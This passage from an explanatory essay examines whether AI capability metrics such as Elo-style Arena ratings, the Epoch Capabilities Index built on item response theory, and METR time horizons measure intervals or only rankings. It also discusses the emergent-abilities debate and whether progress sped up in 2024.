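The stronger objections concern the choices themselves. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that preferences elicited from language models were highly unstable across ways of presenting the question. A forced choice also prevents the model from answering that two lives count equally. If the researcher alternates the order of the options, a model that always picks the first one will choose each outcome half the time, and the fit can't distinguish this pattern from true indifference.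 An exchange rate can therefore be meaningful in the technical sense but reflect how the model tends to answer such questions rather than a value that guides it elsewhere.

### Elo ratings and item response theory

The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, has the formula

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)).

An Elo lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, whatever the two ratings are, if a draw counts as half a win. Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena compute similar ratings from users' votes between two models' answers. If model A has a rating of 1,500 and model B 1,200, calling A 25% better is not meaningful, because adding 1,000 to both ratings would change the figure to 14% without changing the odds. A rating S can be converted into a strength, 10^(S/400), which is on a ratio scale. A's strength is 5.6 times B's, so its odds of winning against any common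 opponent are 5.6 times as high.

Lewis argues that winning is nearly all we mean by ability in games, but not in most other tasks. If one model outscores another in 99.9% of programming contests, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but few people would call it 1,000 times better at programming. A small but reliable advantage is enough to produce such odds.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, replaces the opponent with a question. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the log odds of a correct answer are the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. One more unit of ability multiplies the odds by 2.72 on every question. But some questions separate strong from weak test-takers more sharply than others, so many tests use a model that also gives each question a slope α. One more unit of ability multiplies the odds by exp(α) in that model,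 so the effect varies by question.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI uses the version with slopes to combine many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which assumes that

score(m, b) = F(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where F is the logistic curve, C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b and α_b are the difficulty and slope of benchmark b. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because models and benchmarks overlap, the fit can compare two models that never took the same test.

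Predicted scores stay the same if a constant is added to all capabilities and difficulties, or if they are all divided by k and every slope is multiplied by k. Ho and colleagues fixed the shift and scale by setting the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65, which Lewis rounds to 2.7. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 (*Methodology*).

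Claude 3.5 Sonnet originally scored 1.81, so these two anchors give the conversion formula new = 23.8 × old + 86.9. The table compares the converted values with scores that Epoch later published in *ECI frontier trend* and *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Original scale | Converted | Later index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.67 | 126.7 | 126.5 |
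| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 130 | 130 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 146.7 | 146.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 150 | 150 |

GPT-5's score is 1.46 times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the old scale and 1.15 times on the new one, so this ratio depends on the choice of scale and can't be used to compare the models. Ratios of gaps between scores do not change with the scale. Ho and colleagues suggest reading the scale this way, and describe o1-mini as half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. On the later index, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, so its lead over GPT-5 was about 60% of GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

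The same gap in capability score can correspond to different changes in benchmark results, because the benchmarks' slopes differ. In Epoch's example, a model must gain about 13 points to go from 20% to 80% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI, but about 35 on the programming test WeirdML.

### Do the intervals come from the data?

In its *FAQ*, Epoch AI calls the scale linear and says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, though it doesn't claim that a score has any meaning by itself. Lewis disputes the claim of linearity because the size of the intervals depends on the assumed link function. With a logistic link and a benchmark slope of 1, going from 27% to 88% is a gain of 3 units, and going from 27% to 50% is a gain of 1. With a linear link, the first gain is only 2.65 times the second.

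Ho and colleagues also fitted a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fit the benchmark data about as well as the logistic curve, explaining 86.8% of the variance against 86.4%. Lewis considers the uncertainty about the curve a fairly minor problem, because most reasonable curves would give a similar broad picture. Even replacing the index with the models' ranks changes little, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97.

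His main objection concerns the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, apart from its position and slope. Without this assumption, the intervals disappear. Let f_b be the curve that turns capability into a score on benchmark b, and let g be any increasing function. Then

f_b(C) = f_b(g⁻¹(g(C))),

so we can replace every capability C by g(C) and every curve f_b by f_b(g⁻¹(·)) without changing a single predicted score. Capability is then on an ordinal scale. Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all have the same curve.

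Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether the Rasch model's ability scale is linear or only ordinal. Van der Linden (1993), in *Measurement Scale in the Rasch Model*, argues that we should allow every transformation that preserves a model's fit. Stretching some parts of the ability scale and squeezing others changes people's positions on it but not their chances on any question, so he concludes that the scale is only ordinal. Linacre and Wright instead define the unit before the experiment, as the distance that multiplies the odds by 2.72, and call the resulting measures linear.

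Van der Linden preserves only the probabilities, while Linacre and Wright also preserve the rule that the difference between ability and difficulty gives the log odds of a correct answer. If a test fits the Rasch model, this rule is an observable regularity, and "Ann's advantage over Bob is twice Bob's over Carl" is meaningful as a statement about log odds on that test. It doesn't imply that Ann's advantage in mathematics is twice as large. In Perrier's proposed measurement theory for AI, one basic relation is "is at least as capable as". A scale that represents only this relation is ordinal, and anyone who wants an interval scale has to name a further relation that the intervals represent.

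For the Epoch index, that relation would be a curve shape shared by all benchmarks. This assumption is testable, but Lewis points out that the index has only about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have been tested on a minority of the benchmarks. He also says that researchers could satisfy the Rasch model by selecting questions carefully, but the result would measure success on only those questions. If they dropped the model's assumptions, they could include everything they care about, but they could only rank the models, not measure the intervals between them.

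Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object to item response theory for another reason. Its estimates depend heavily on which systems and benchmarks are in the data. They instead wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, and had a language model use them to rate 16,108 questions from 0 to 5 or above. A system's ability on each scale then doesn't depend on which other systems took the test. The distance between levels 2 and 3 is still a convention, though, because it depends on how the rubric describes them.

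Several readers of Lewis's essay accepted much of it. One wrote that nearly everyone who works on these metrics agrees. Another replied that temperature has the same problem. Thermometers based on different physical effects agree only at the points where someone has calibrated them to match, and even kelvins need not be the right unit for every purpose. Lewis had also compared the metrics to temperature. Physicists eventually found a theory that justified one temperature scale, and he hopes, without much confidence, that AI researchers might do the same.

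### Time horizons

The research group METR measures capability in units of human time. It times people on about 230 tasks, mostly in software, or estimates how long the tasks would take them. It then fits each model's success rate with

P(success) = F(β(ln h − ln t)),

where t is the human time for the task and F is the logistic curve. The 50% time horizon h is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Because METR measures difficulty in minutes, horizons have a true zero and "twice the horizon" is meaningful. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, which criticises the scales of most benchmarks, is more relaxed about this one because it estimates a real quantity.

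Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes and Opus 4.5 had one of 293. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to the horizon, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is 1.3 doublings. He prefers the logarithm because the time people need seems to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. He thinks the exponential curve may reflect how people complete tasks more than it reflects AI.

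The choice between the two scales also explains an apparent conflict. The Epoch index has risen roughly in a straight line while time horizons have grown exponentially. Ho and colleagues found that the formula

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

explains 85% of the variation in log horizons, where C is capability on their original scale. A straight line in C is therefore an exponential curve in horizons. As a commenter on Lewis's essay put it, the two are the same thing in different units. Neither graph can show by itself whether "AI capability" grows linearly or exponentially.

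METR itself makes narrower claims. Its *Time horizon limitations* (2026) stresses that a horizon is not the length of time an AI can work alone, and that doubling it does not double how much work people can automate. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The note's author, who was also a main author on the original study, cares most about the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months. This choice is sensible under the test for meaningfulness, because if faster programmers had halved every task time, all horizons would be half as long but the doubling time would be the same.

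The success rate that defines the horizon is another convention. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so if all models have the same β, it is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and grows at the same rate. If β differs, the two horizons can rank models differently. A model with h = 8 hours and β = 0.5 has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, while one with h = 4 hours and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of one hour. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the length of the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than people. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

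Time horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot* describes a model that succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes, because failing all of the few tasks lasting two to four hours pulled the curve down. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. Removing the failures on easy tasks allowed a steeper curve, which crossed 50% earlier.

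When METR fitted other reasonable curves to the same model's results, the estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon, mostly within the already wide error bars. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty. Predictions of held-out results were best when all models shared one slope, which supports treating a change of threshold as only a change of unit. The choice of curve matters more for forecasts. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four models of progress that give similar past trajectories and describe the data equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

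### Has progress sped up?

In an analysis that included older results, Ho and colleagues found a possible speed-up of about 1.7 times in mid-2024. Whether progress is gradually speeding up depends on the scale, because rescaling with an increasing function can make a straight trend curve up or down. A sudden change of speed depends less on the scale. If capability rises at rate v before some date and 1.7v after it, a smooth increasing function multiplies both rates at that date by its slope at the level reached, so the ratio is still 1.7. The scale could create such a kink artificially only if it bent sharply at the level that models reached in 2024.

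Lewis suggests that it did. Reasoning models appeared at about the same time as many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. METR's tasks have a similar break between very short software actions and longer tasks that require many steps, so time horizons may not be independent evidence of a speed-up. Lewis admits that this is far from conclusive, since the same pattern could arise if the newer benchmarks are more discriminating and the index corrects for it properly.

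The debate about "emergent abilities" was an earlier case of a curve whose shape depended on the metric. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from metrics such as exact match, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer. If a model gets each of five tokens right with a probability of 50%, 80% or 95%, it gets the whole answer right 3%, 33% or 77% of the time. Exact-match scores can therefore stay near zero and then shoot up even when accuracy per token rises smoothly.

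Both curves describe the same models correctly, and each supports a claim about its own metric. The jump matters to a user who needs the whole answer, but it isn't evidence of a sudden change inside the model. The same arithmetic could make METR's longer tasks better than its short ones at distinguishing between models, since a task with many steps requires success at every step.

A practical check is to repeat an analysis on another scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic studies represent AI capabilities, tested three hypotheses with the Epoch index. The first two also held with Chatbot Arena ratings and the Artificial Analysis benchmark index. The third held with the Arena ratings but not with the Artificial Analysis index, so readers who cite it should name the scales on which it holds.

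Lewis prefers specific questions, such as how many security incidents AI causes, to questions about general capability. For a broad summary, he considers economic indicators the least bad, because people care about money and jobs directly. Revenue is also on a ratio scale, so "revenue doubled" is meaningful in any currency at a fixed exchange rate. But revenue trends are not necessarily reliable forecasts. A commenter calculated that if Anthropic's revenue trend continued, its revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.
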